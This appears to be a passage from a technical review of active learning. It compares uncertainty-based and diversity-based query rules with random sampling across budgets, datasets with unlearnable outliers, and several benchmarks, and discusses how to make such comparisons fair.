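with p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. After m random labels, one more easy label reduces the error at a rate of 0.8e^(−0.8m), and one more hard label at a rate of 0.02e^(−0.02m). The easy label is worth more until m reaches about 4.7, after which the hard one is. Early on, easy examples bring quick gains over most of the data. Once the model has learned them, nearly all the remaining errors are in the hard part.

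The units are arbitrary, so the model does not predict when a real network will reach this point. It also assumes that labels in one part give no information about the other, although a network uses the same features for both. The logistic regression analysis suggests a different reason for a reversal, which is that the influence of the noise weakens as the number of labels approaches the number of features.

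Bae and colleagues measured the effect across label budgets in *Uncertainty Herding*. The table gives the average difference in accuracy from random sampling, in percentage points. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. For ImageNet, they trained a small classifier on fixed features from DINO, a network pretrained without labels. MaxHerding is a version of ProbCover without a sharp cutoff at the radius.

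| Rule | CIFAR-10, low budget | CIFAR-10, middle | CIFAR-10, high | ImageNet, low | ImageNet, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −1.8 | −1.6 | +2.2 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Core-set | −2.7 | −13 | −10 | −6.6 | −12 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | +4.9 | −0.8 | +4.9 | −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +6.2 | +0.1 | +10.6 | −1.2 |

The reversal is clear on CIFAR-10 but only partial on ImageNet. On ImageNet, TypiClust goes from well above random sampling to well below it as the budget grows, but the uncertainty rules beat random sampling even at low budgets, though choosing typical images still worked better there. Good pretrained features may give the classifier usable uncertainty scores from the start.

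Uncertainty sampling helps less at high budgets than choosing typical images does at low budgets. At high budgets on CIFAR-100, margin sampling gained 1.1 points and entropy lost 0.6. Core-set selection did worse than random sampling on every dataset at every budget, although it has done well at large budgets elsewhere. Bae and colleagues sorted the budgets into low, middle and high by hand, and they describe these categories partly by which selection rules do best in them. The table therefore illustrates the reversal but doesn't independently test when it happens.

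Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, tried to locate the switch from measurements. During each run they tracked quantities such as how well the labelled images matched the whole dataset, how spread out they were and how much the loss on new labels fell after retraining. They then fitted connected straight lines to these curves and looked for the points where the slopes changed:

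| Data and features | First switch (labels) | Second switch (labels) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 8,300 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6,700 | 37,900 |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR features | 700 | 11,000 |

On CIFAR-100 without pretraining, TypiClust led by about two points up to roughly 5,000 labels. Core-set selection then began to overtake it, and entropy, BADGE and similar rules scored highest after about 30,000. By then, more than half of the 50,000 training images are already labelled, so active learning can save little further labelling. With pretrained features, both switches happened much earlier.

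The order of the phases is more convincing than their number. Machnio and colleagues chose three phases as the simplest adequate description, but the statistical criterion they report kept improving up to five segments, the most they tried, even though it penalises extra segments. The switch points also moved when they allowed more segments.

### Telling which rule to use

The number of labels per class does not reliably indicate when the first switch comes. Machnio and colleagues found it at 500 labels per class on CIFAR-10, 67 on CIFAR-100 and 7 on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR features, but only after the runs had finished. One of their measurements also compares the classes in the labelled set with those in the whole dataset, and a practitioner with an unlabelled pool does not know the classes in the whole dataset.

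Hacohen and Weinshall proposed a test called SelectAL in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023). It drops a few typical, untypical or random images from the existing labelled set and retrains the model. If dropping typical images hurts the model more than dropping random ones, and dropping untypical images hurts it less, then typical images are the valuable ones and the budget counts as low. The opposite result means the budget is high. The test needs no new labels for training, but it needs many training runs and a held-out labelled set. Bae and colleagues tried to reproduce it without the original code and got inconsistent results.

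Their own method, UHerding, combines coverage and uncertainty in one score, which avoids having to choose between them. It scores a candidate by how much closer labeling it would bring the rest of the pool to a labeled image, giving more weight to images the model is unsure about. With few labels, correcting the model's overconfidence makes all images look about equally uncertain, so the score depends mostly on coverage. As labels accumulate, the method shrinks the coverage radius until each candidate covers little more than itself, and the score depends mostly on the candidate's own uncertainty. In its developers' own tests, UHerding beat random sampling at every budget level on all five datasets, by 0.8 to 11.2 points.

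Any method that relies on pretrained features also depends on the choice of features. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Machnio and colleagues found that TypiClust barely beat random sampling when it used features from BYOL, a self-supervised method, but passed 50% accuracy at the same budget with features from another, MoCo v3. In one medical-image comparison in *MedCAL-Bench* (2025), with 4% of the images labelled, TypiClust scored 59.8 with features from one version of the DINOv2 network and 46.1 with features from a larger version. ProbCover's score fell much less, from 69.8 to 66.3. A practitioner with only a few dozen labels has little data for testing which features suit the task.

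## Outliers that a model cannot learn, in visual question answering

Uncertainty sampling can fail even with hundreds of thousands of labels if much of the pool consists of examples that the model cannot learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found this problem in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image, such as "What is the word on the wall?" They treated each common answer as a class, which turns the task into ordinary classification.

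They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Questions in the pool | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-Sports | 5,000 | 20 |
| VQA-Food | 4,000 | 20 |
| VQA-2 | 400,000 | 3,130 |
| GQA | 900,000 | 1,842 |

People wrote the questions in VQA-2, while those in GQA are synthetic. Karamcheti and colleagues made two subsets of VQA-2, VQA-Sports and VQA-Food, to check that having thousands of possible answers was not the only reason active learning failed.

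The five models ranged from logistic regression on pretrained features to LXMERT, a large transformer pretrained on paired images and text. The public version of LXMERT had been trained on the questions in these datasets, so the researchers obtained a copy trained without them.

### Seven query rules against random sampling

Karamcheti and colleagues compared random sampling with least confidence, entropy, entropy averaged over dropout passes, BALD and three versions of core-set selection, which measured distance using features of the question, the image or both. Each run began with labels for 5% to 50% of the pool and added another 10% per round, or 40,000 examples on VQA-2.

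No rule consistently beat random sampling. On VQA-Sports, every rule roughly matched random sampling with BUTD, one of the stronger models, and did worse with LXMERT. Least confidence did slightly better than random sampling on the two small datasets with one older network, but that network's results varied the most between runs. On VQA-2, the rules did relatively better when half the pool was already labelled, but still no better than random sampling. There was little left to gain by then, since labelling the other 200,000 questions raised accuracy by only 2%.

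Overlap within batches could explain why active learning did not help, and core-set selection should have reduced that overlap. But a full core-set run on VQA-2 would have taken up to nine days, so the researchers compressed the features and updated the distances only once every 2,000 picks. Between updates, the method could pick near-copies of the same example. The small datasets are a better test because the researchers ran core-set selection in full on them, with batches of about 500, and it still did not help.

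### Mapping what a model can learn

To find out what the rules were choosing, Karamcheti and colleagues used dataset maps, a tool from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. A dataset map requires training a model on fully labelled data and recording, after each pass through the data (an epoch), the probability p that the model gives to an example's correct label. Over E epochs, each example gets two coordinates:

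confidence μ = (p₁ + … + p_E) / E

variability σ = √(((p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²) / E)

Confidence here concerns the correct label, whereas the least-confidence rule uses whichever label the model prefers. Three invented examples illustrate the main regions of a map:

| Region | p after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
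| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.127 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.004 |

Between 25% and 30% of the visual questions were hard to learn. Wrong labels were too rare in these datasets to explain so many, although Swayamdipta and colleagues had found that such examples often have them. Karamcheti and colleagues looked at a random sample of 100 hard questions and found that every one belonged to a recognisable group. In VQA-2, some questions required reading text in the image, and others required outside knowledge, such as what the symbol on a car's hood is often associated with. In GQA, some questions had several right answers, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds many things, and others needed several steps of reasoning.

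Collective outliers are groups of examples that differ from the rest of the data but resemble one another, so an individual example may not look unusual.

The query rules picked many of these outliers. Karamcheti and colleagues classed an example as "impossible" if the model's confidence on it was below 0.25. Least confidence and BALD selected a large share of impossible examples in the early rounds and chose easier ones only as the impossible ones became scarcer. VQA-2 had enough hard-to-learn questions to fill more than two batches.

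### Removing the outliers

To test whether the outliers caused the failure, Karamcheti and colleagues deleted the examples with the lowest product of confidence and variability, then ran active learning again on the rest. When they deleted half the pool, the query rules were two to three times as label-efficient as random sampling. The advantage was smaller when they deleted a quarter and smaller still when they deleted a tenth.

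This is good evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers changed the pool and the advantage grew as they deleted more examples. The deletion was not very precise, though. At most 30% of the examples were hard to learn, so deleting half the pool must have removed many others. Some of these were probably examples that a model learns immediately, because their variability is close to zero, which makes the product tiny too. But uncertainty rules seldom pick very easy examples, so deleting those should mainly have helped random sampling.

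Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test on text, where the task was to decide whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They mixed 20,000 examples from each of three datasets (SNLI, ANLI and WANLI), started with 500 labels and added 500 per round up to 4,000. They then deleted the quarter of the pool with the lowest products and repeated the experiment. The table gives the difference in accuracy from random sampling on the same pool, in percentage points. MNLI is a fourth dataset that was not in the pool.

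| Test set | Entropy, full pool | Entropy, after deletion | BALD, full pool | BALD, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| ANLI | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| WANLI | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| MNLI | +1.2 | +3.6 | −0.1 | +1.6 |

Seven of the eight differences moved in favour of the uncertainty rule. Most of the changes are about the size of the variation between runs, so the overall direction is more convincing than any single change. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz's rule, which looks for images or texts unlike the labelled ones, did not benefit overall. This fits the explanation, because that rule had not favoured difficult examples.

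Hard examples are sometimes worth labeling. Snijders and colleagues trained models on 4,000 examples of chosen difficulty. On SNLI, models trained only on hard and impossible examples scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three answers, while those trained on easy and medium examples scored 86%. But on ANLI, which is much harder, a mix of medium and hard examples gave the best result. Many of ANLI's "impossible" examples have correct labels but require skills such as working out someone's age from a date of birth. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the hardest-to-learn third of a commonsense reasoning dataset made better training data than a random third, with 77.9% accuracy against 73.3%. That dataset had relatively few hard-to-learn examples, so the hardest third probably included many that the model could learn.

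### Uncertainty that a label can reduce

A model may be uncertain about an example because it has not yet learned something that more labels could teach it, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. It may also be uncertain because the answer is partly random, and this aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the model has.

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, write the two as parts of the expected cross-entropy loss. If p stands for the true class probabilities of an example and q for the model's, then

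expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The entropy H(p) is the aleatoric part, which no model can reduce. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over the classes, is the epistemic part, and it falls to zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

Suppose the softmax output q is (0.5, 0.5) for two images. The first is so blurred that annotators would split evenly, so the label distribution p is also (0.5, 0.5). The aleatoric part is then 0.69 nats and the epistemic part is zero. The second image clearly shows a cat, so p is (1, 0), the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is 0.69 nats. An entropy rule gives both images the same score because it uses only q.

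Better calibrated probabilities would not solve this. A model might give each of a hundred images a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, when fifty are obviously cats and fifty are obviously dogs. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated on those images, even though it could still learn from labels to tell the cats from the dogs.

Some collective outliers are hard to classify as either aleatoric or epistemic. "What is on the shelf?" has aleatoric uncertainty if the annotator could name any of several objects. A word on a wall may be clear to a person, but the image features from an object recogniser may not capture the lettering. If they don't, no number of labels will teach a network that relies on those features to read. Whether a label can reduce the uncertainty therefore depends on the model as well as the example. BALD is meant to select examples with epistemic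 uncertainty, but it chose these questions too, because the model's predictions for them varied across dropout passes.

Khorasani and colleagues tested how much active learning would gain from perfectly separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They trained generative models on real images and treated those models as the true source of the data, so they could calculate p exactly. Querying by the true epistemic uncertainty used labels more efficiently than standard query rules that mix the two kinds, but real learners don't have access to p.

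Results with estimated uncertainty conflict. In *Decoupled PFNs* (2026), epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in tests on five regression datasets, when examples were queried one at a time. Across the paper's experiments, the benefit was largest when the data were noisy. In the classification tests in *probly* (2026), total uncertainty consistently did better than epistemic uncertainty. The paper suggests this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful. The gap was large on one tabular dataset but less clear on CIFAR-10, whose images are mostly unambiguous.

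Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not be the ideal query score for active learning. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the usual scores estimate how much the model could improve on the input being scored. The ideal score would estimate how much labeling that input would improve the retrained model on other inputs. A model may be able to learn a strange image completely without getting any better at ordinary ones.

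### Querying what the model can learn

If the labels are already known, it is possible to measure learnability more directly. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, train a second model on separate data and score each example by

reducible loss = current model's loss − second model's loss.

A mislabelled image has a high loss under both models, so its reducible loss is low. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels changed at random, training on the examples with the highest reducible loss reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for ordinary training and 28% for training on the examples with the highest loss. High loss is therefore a poor basis for choosing examples when labels are noisy, which may help explain why Sener and Savarese's loss-based oracle did badly. But calculating reducible loss requires each example's label, so active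 learning cannot use it to choose which examples to label.

A query rule has to guess learnability from examples that already have labels. *Cartography Active Learning* (Zhang and Plank, 2021) draws a dataset map of the labelled set and uses it to look for examples on the border between ambiguous and hard to learn. Lan, Menzies and Xu (2025), in *Smart Cuts*, instead filter the choices of an existing rule. Their task is to detect security flaws in computer code:

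1. Train a model on a labelled dataset, draw its map and save the hard-to-learn examples.
2. In each round of active learning on new data, let the usual rule pick 125 candidates.
3. Discard the 25 that most resemble the saved examples, and label the other 100.

They measured performance with F1, a score that balances missed flaws against false alarms. On Big-Vul, a collection of code from open-source projects, filtering raised the average F1 over ten rounds by 8% for an uncertainty rule and by 33% for a rule that picks cluster centres. Across all their models and datasets, filtering significantly improved on the unfiltered rule in six of ten comparisons. That count may be too high, because the tests treat the rounds of a run as independent, although each round keeps all the earlier labels.

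The labelled dataset in step 1 is a bigger limitation. On Big-Vul, that dataset had roughly 9,000 training examples, while the active learning run used 1,500 labels. The method therefore suits someone who already has a large labelled set from a similar source, but it would save little labelling for someone starting with no labels.

### Pools with off-topic examples

Some examples are learnable but irrelevant. *SAMOSA* (2025) gives the example of a mammal classifier whose pool contains pictures of birds, where every bird sent to an annotator wastes a label. Pools collected from the web are likely to contain many irrelevant examples.

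BALD is vulnerable to outliers because it values any information about the model's weights. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) showed this with artificial points in a plane. As the pool grew, it contained more extreme points, BALD chose those, and accuracy fell. With 100,000 points, BALD did far worse than random sampling, although the pool came from the same distribution as the test data.

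Their alternative is EPIG, the score that Hu and Mussmann later used, which counts only the information a label gives about predictions on inputs of interest. In one test, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, and annotators marked the other digits as "neither". EPIG beat random sampling and BALD, and its lead over BALD was much larger than on a pool without off-topic digits. It still did well when the researchers drew the inputs of interest from the mixed pool, so it did not need a clean sample of 1s and 7s.

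## Benchmarks that repeat the comparison with random sampling

The unlearnable questions in visual question answering are one reason query rules can fail to beat random sampling, but they don't show how common such failures are. Benchmarks provide better evidence of this by running many rules on several datasets with the same training procedure, though their results also conflict.

Some of the strongest evidence against active learning comes from Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*. They began with labels for 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and added another 10% per round, up to 40%. For each rule, they drew five random starting sets and trained the network five times from each. Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?*, studied regression, in which a network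 predicts numbers, such as the noise from an aircraft wing or the drag on a yacht's hull, instead of a class.

The classic rules did better in other benchmarks. Gashi, Deng and Elezi (2024), in *Deep Active Learning*, found that entropy scored two to seven points above random sampling on all four of their image datasets. In *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning* (2022), all three uncertainty scores beat random sampling on several image datasets, including SVHN, where margin sampling scored 0.837 and random sampling 0.811.

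In *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*, Lu, Li and Lin (2023) used a support vector machine on tabular data and queried one example at a time. Uncertainty sampling performed best on most of their datasets, and the final version, *An Expanded Benchmark That Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (Lu and colleagues, 2025), reports the same result. In *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) covered images, text and tables, and found that the best query rule depended on the kind of data.

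| Benchmark | Data | Rules besides random | Runs per setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munjal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 25 | No rule differed significantly from random |
| Ren and colleagues | 8 regression problems | 11 | 5 | 8 rules sometimes lost to random |
| Gashi and colleagues | 4 image datasets | 5 | 5 | No rule clearly beat entropy overall |
| Lu and colleagues | Tables, two classes | 17 | 100 (10 on large datasets) | Uncertainty sampling usually best, but over half the rules had no significant advantage over random |
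| Werner and colleagues | Images, text, tables | 11 | 50 | Margin sampling had the best average rank |

### How the network is trained

Munjal and colleagues argue that many reported gains came from poorly trained networks. Sinha and colleagues had reported 76.0% accuracy for random sampling with 40% of CIFAR-10 labelled, but Munjal and colleagues reached 77.3% with random sampling and half as many labels. A selection rule that beats the weaker baseline may offer no gain over a well-tuned one.

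They then added two kinds of regularisation to the training. Random augmentation randomly distorts the training images, and stochastic weight averaging averages snapshots of the network's weights from different points in training. With 10% of the images labelled, the two techniques raised random sampling's accuracy from 69.5% to 79.9%. Doubling the number of labels without either technique raised it only to 77.3%.

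Changing the training could also remove a rule's lead. The next table gives the accuracy, averaged over five runs, of an 18-layer ResNet with 30% of CIFAR-10 labelled. Adam and SGD are common optimisers, and the adversarial rule is the one Sinha and colleagues proposed.

| Training | Random | Core-set | Adversarial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 77.3% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| SGD | 84.1% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
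| Adam with strong regularisation | 89.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% |

Munjal and colleagues had selected these images while training a VGG-16, so the experiment also tests whether the images suit a different network. But each rule's images are the same in every row, so the change in training alone removed the 2.3-point lead.

Active learning can still beat random sampling when training is stronger. In Gashi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 20,000 labels (40% of the training set), random sampling scored 91.9%, above the 89.7% that Munjal and colleagues reached with strong regularisation. Entropy sampling scored 2.5 points higher than random sampling in the same tests. On CIFAR-100, random sampling scored 66.7% and entropy sampling scored 3.2 points higher.

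Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. Suppose a rule's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is within the range Munjal and colleagues observed. The difference between two averages of 25 independent runs then has a standard error of about 0.4 points. They could easily have missed a gain of half a point, but they would probably have detected a gain of 2.5 points.

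Batch size may explain part of the difference between the two groups' results. Munjal and colleagues usually labelled about 5,000 images per round, while Gashi and colleagues labelled 1,000. But when Gashi and colleagues increased their batches to 2,000, entropy sampling still ended two points above random sampling. The two groups also trained their networks differently, so comparing their results cannot isolate the cause.

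Learning from the unlabelled images can improve accuracy far more than the choice of query rule. In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) found that active learning barely beat random sampling once the model also learned from unlabelled images, which greatly improved accuracy. They also found active learning sensitive to changes in data augmentation. Gashi and colleagues used MixMatch, a method that trains on labelled and unlabelled images together. With 250 randomly chosen labels, it reached 87.6% on CIFAR-10, about the same as ordinary training with 10,000. Choosing the images to label by entropy instead of at random added 1.3 points at 250 labels and 0.6 at 4,000.

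Reusing the previous round's weights saves time, but it can reduce accuracy early on. With 2,000 labels chosen by entropy, Gashi and colleagues got 66.9% accuracy when they trained from scratch and 63.9% when they continued from the previous round's weights. The difference had disappeared by 20,000 labels.

### Coding errors and mismatched models

Some of the conflict comes from mistakes. Gashi and colleagues report that the official code for Sinha and colleagues' adversarial rule mistakenly measures accuracy on the training images, and that the rule did not beat random sampling when Gashi and colleagues tested it. This casts some doubt on the Caltech-256 and ImageNet results described earlier, in which Monte Carlo dropout did worse than random sampling. In Gashi and colleagues' tests on Caltech-256, all three uncertainty rules did worse than random sampling at 4,000 labels but one to two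 points better at 10,000.

Lu and colleagues investigated why one older benchmark favoured uncertainty sampling while another favoured a rule that learns from past data how to query. They found that the second benchmark's code did not shuffle the data, which distorted its random baseline. They also traced the disagreement to using one kind of model to choose the examples and another to learn from them.

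An example near the flat boundary of a logistic regression can be far from the curved boundary of a support vector machine, which makes its label much less useful to the support vector machine. When the same kind of model was used to select the examples and then trained on them, uncertainty sampling was again competitive. On a dataset of sonar echoes, its accuracy averaged 77.6% over the whole run, compared with 74.6% for random sampling. On a heart disease dataset, it averaged 81.6%, compared with 80.5%. These averages understate the largest leads because the runs continued until every example in the pool had a label, when all selection rules must give the same accuracy.

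*ALPBench* (2024), another benchmark on tabular data, found that the choice of learning algorithm mattered most, more than the choice of query rule, and that each query rule suited some datasets better than others.

Two benchmarks disagree on CIFAR-10 for no obvious reason. Gashi and colleagues found that entropy did best and least confidence did no better than random sampling, while Werner and colleagues found that least confidence did best and entropy did only slightly better than random sampling. The two scores can rank images differently when there are ten classes, but a reversal this large suggests that some detail of the code or training caused it. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz had already suspected that a programming error caused one poor result for entropy.

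### Pool size and repeated images

In regression problems like those Ren and colleagues studied, researchers can often generate as many unlabelled inputs as they want, so they have to choose a pool size. Ren and colleagues queried 40 points per round for 50 rounds, each time from a fresh pool of between 80 and 2,560 candidates.

A larger pool contains candidates with higher scores, but it also contains more near-copies of them. If the inputs lie on a line and the model's uncertainty falls steadily on either side of a single peak, the 40 most uncertain of 80 evenly spaced candidates cover half the line, while the 40 most uncertain of 2,560 cover less than 2%. On a robot-arm problem, Ren and colleagues confirmed that the batches chosen by uncertainty-based rules became less diverse as the pool grew. No pool size worked best for every problem.

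Only three of the eleven rules never did worse than random sampling: core-set selection, a version of it that also spreads out the predicted outputs, and a rule that combines distance with disagreement between networks. All three favour inputs that are far apart. But two other rules that favour diversity, a version of core-set selection that also considers density and a regression version of Cluster-Margin, sometimes did worse than random sampling.

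The test conditions also favoured rules that spread their labels evenly. Ren and colleagues drew the test points uniformly from the input space, which had only 1 to 14 dimensions. Covering such a space takes far fewer labels than covering the space of possible photographs. Their results therefore support using diversity for small scientific models, but are weaker evidence for using it in image classification.

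Gashi and colleagues ran a similar test on images, using a dataset with five copies of every CIFAR-10 image. With 5,000 labels, entropy sampling reached 55.8% accuracy and random sampling reached 81.0%. Entropy sampling's accuracy rose to 82.8% when they first drew 10,000 random images in each round and then queried the 1,000 with the highest entropy among those. Only about 15% of the images in such a draw have another copy in it, which leaves far fewer duplicates to query.

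The entropy results in the paper's main comparison match the version with this random step. On ordinary CIFAR-10 with 2,000 labels, entropy without the step scored 65.4%, no better than random sampling at 65.5%. With 20,000 labels it scored 94.3%, almost the same as the version with the step. The paper's advice to use entropy therefore applies best to a rule that includes some randomness.

### Why three runs are not enough

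Many active learning studies repeat each experiment only three to five times. To see how reliable this is, Werner and colleagues ran margin sampling 100 times on Splice, a dataset of gene sequences. They then repeatedly drew three of these runs at random and averaged them, as a study with three repeats would. Margin sampling beat random sampling on average over all 100 runs, but some of the three-run averages were below random sampling and others were well above it. Five-run averages also fell on both sides, while averages of 50 runs stayed close to the true value.

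Suppose a rule's true advantage over random sampling is one percentage point, but the advantage measured in a single run has a standard deviation of two points. The average of three runs then has a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points, and the rule would look worse than random sampling in roughly one such study in five. With 50 runs, the standard error falls to 0.28 points, and the rule would look worse in only about one study in 5,000.

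Rankings are even less stable, because the gaps between rules are usually smaller than their gaps over random sampling. If a second rule has a true advantage of half a point over random sampling, and its results vary independently and as much as the better rule's, a three-run study will rank it above the better rule 38% of the time, and a 50-run study 11% of the time. When Werner and colleagues redid their whole benchmark with three runs drawn from the 50, the results on individual datasets changed significantly, and so did the final ranking.

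The next table gives average ranks from the full benchmark, where lower is better and 13 is the worst possible. Splice, DNA and USPS are tabular datasets, although USPS comes from scanned digits. TopV2 and News are text datasets.

| Rule | Splice | DNA | USPS | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | TopV2 | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Least confidence | 9.6 | 11.1 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
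| Entropy | 6.8 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| BALD | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| Core-set | 7.3 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Random | 9.4 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 8.3 |

Margin sampling ranks above random sampling on all seven datasets. Least confidence, entropy and core-set selection each rank below random sampling on three. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* likewise found that only margin-based rules beat random sampling overall.

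Two features of the benchmark make active learning look somewhat better than it might in practice. Werner and colleagues selected tabular datasets on which most rules had a significant advantage over random sampling, so the results don't measure how often such an advantage exists. Ranks also leave out the size of each difference, so a rule can rank several places higher while gaining only a fraction of a point.

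### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair test, the researcher first tunes the training procedure, then gives every rule, including random sampling, the same starting sets, label budgets and batch sizes. The researcher also has to fix any settings specific to a query rule in advance, because a practitioner can't run active learning several times and keep the best result without paying for the extra labels.

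Random sampling also needs repeated runs. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) treats this as the minimum standard, noting that reported accuracy for random sampling has differed by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. It also recommends publishing paired learning curves so others can compare the rules at any budget. The test set should be a separate, representative sample, because examples chosen by active learning are not typical of the data.

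Published averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough check. The table below uses Gashi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where each figure is an average of five runs followed by the standard deviation. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the difference, worked out from those figures and treating the runs as independent:

difference ± t × √((s₁² + s₂²) / 5),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and t is about 2.4 to 2.7 here.

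| Labels | Random | Entropy | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 65.5 ± 0.7 | 66.9 ± 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.4 |
| 3,000 | 73.7 ± 0.9 | 76.1 ± 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.4 |
| 20,000 | 91.9 ± 0.4 | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 |

At 2,000 labels, the one-standard-deviation ranges around the two averages overlap and the interval for the difference includes zero, so entropy may be no better than random sampling. At 3,000 labels, the ranges still overlap slightly (random sampling's reaches 74.6 and entropy's begins at 74.5), but the interval for the difference excludes zero. Overlapping ranges alone do not show that two rules perform equally well. By 20,000 labels, the ranges are far apart and entropy's gain is clear.

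At 1,000 labels, before either rule had chosen an image, random sampling averaged 51.8% and entropy 50.7%, so the gap can only be noise. Pairing runs with the same starting set and initial weights, then averaging the differences within pairs, would remove some of that noise.

*Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (Mohan, Manjunath and colleagues, 2026) used an untrained network to choose the first 10,000 images, then added 5,000 per round, and concluded that querying low-confidence images usually worked best. On SVHN, this rule reached 91.8% with 15,000 labels and 95.8% by the end of the run. Random sampling reached 90.5% with only 10,000 labels. Without a baseline matched for label count, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of more labels.

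Most of the other accuracies in the comparison come from earlier papers with different labeling budgets. Mohan and colleagues' own tests give little evidence that querying low-confidence images helps. With 40,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer ResNet, accuracy was 92.7% whether they queried the images with the lowest confidence scores or the highest. By then, 80% of the training images had labels, so the two rules had chosen mostly the same images.

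### Pretrained vision and language models

Networks now often start from pretrained features, which changes what they can learn from each new label. Werner and colleagues tested this by passing data through a fixed network pretrained without labels and training only a single layer on top. Random sampling's average rank improved from 9.2 to 7.6, while BADGE's worsened from 5.1 to 6.0 and margin sampling's barely changed. Good features therefore seem to narrow the gap between random sampling and some of the stronger rules, although the two averages cover somewhat different datasets.

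Hu and Mussmann also found that BADGE did barely better than random sampling in tests on pretrained features. However, Bae and colleagues' MaxHerding achieved larger gains with very few labels on fixed ImageNet features.

Mohan and colleagues also tried pretrained networks. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the low-confidence rule scored 56.4% with a pretrained ResNet and 56.0% with one trained from scratch. BADGE scored 56.7%, averaged over three runs. They also tested DINOv2, a large vision model, and found that pretraining helped. These tests compare pretraining with training from scratch, so they do not show whether low-confidence queries beat random ones.

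*Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023) recommends BADGE both for ordinary training and for networks pretrained without labels. It accepts a rule that only matches random sampling in some settings if the rule brings gains in others, but considers entropy's large losses in some settings a serious problem. This standard is sensible when the user can't tell in advance which setting applies. Either kind of rule requires extra computation, and a bad choice also wastes labels.

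For language models, the labels are often preferences. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests whether choosing these pairs actively works better than choosing them at random with the same label budget. The active method selects cases where the model is uncertain, then filters them by the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers.

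The active rule had trouble beating random choice, possibly because the current model generates the candidate answers. Random pairs may therefore already be varied and relevant to what the model still has to learn, which leaves less for a query rule to improve.

### Always, often or under certain conditions

In these benchmarks, classic query rules sometimes beat random sampling on deep networks. Entropy sampling did better than random sampling on all four image datasets in Gashi and colleagues' benchmark, and margin sampling ranked above random sampling on all seven datasets in Werner and colleagues' benchmark.

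The word "often" is defensible for some rules, such as least confidence and entropy in Werner and colleagues' benchmark, but not for the whole group. Whether it holds also depends heavily on the datasets and budgets the researchers chose. On CIFAR-100, for example, Gashi and colleagues' entropy rule was 2.3 points behind random sampling at 5,000 labels but 3.2 points ahead at 20,000.

Uncertainty rules can lose to random sampling when labels are scarce relative to the difficulty of the task, when the pool contains many near-copies or unlearnable examples, or when one model chooses which examples to label for training another. None of these conditions guarantees a loss. Margin sampling beat random sampling on Open Images even with batches of a million examples.

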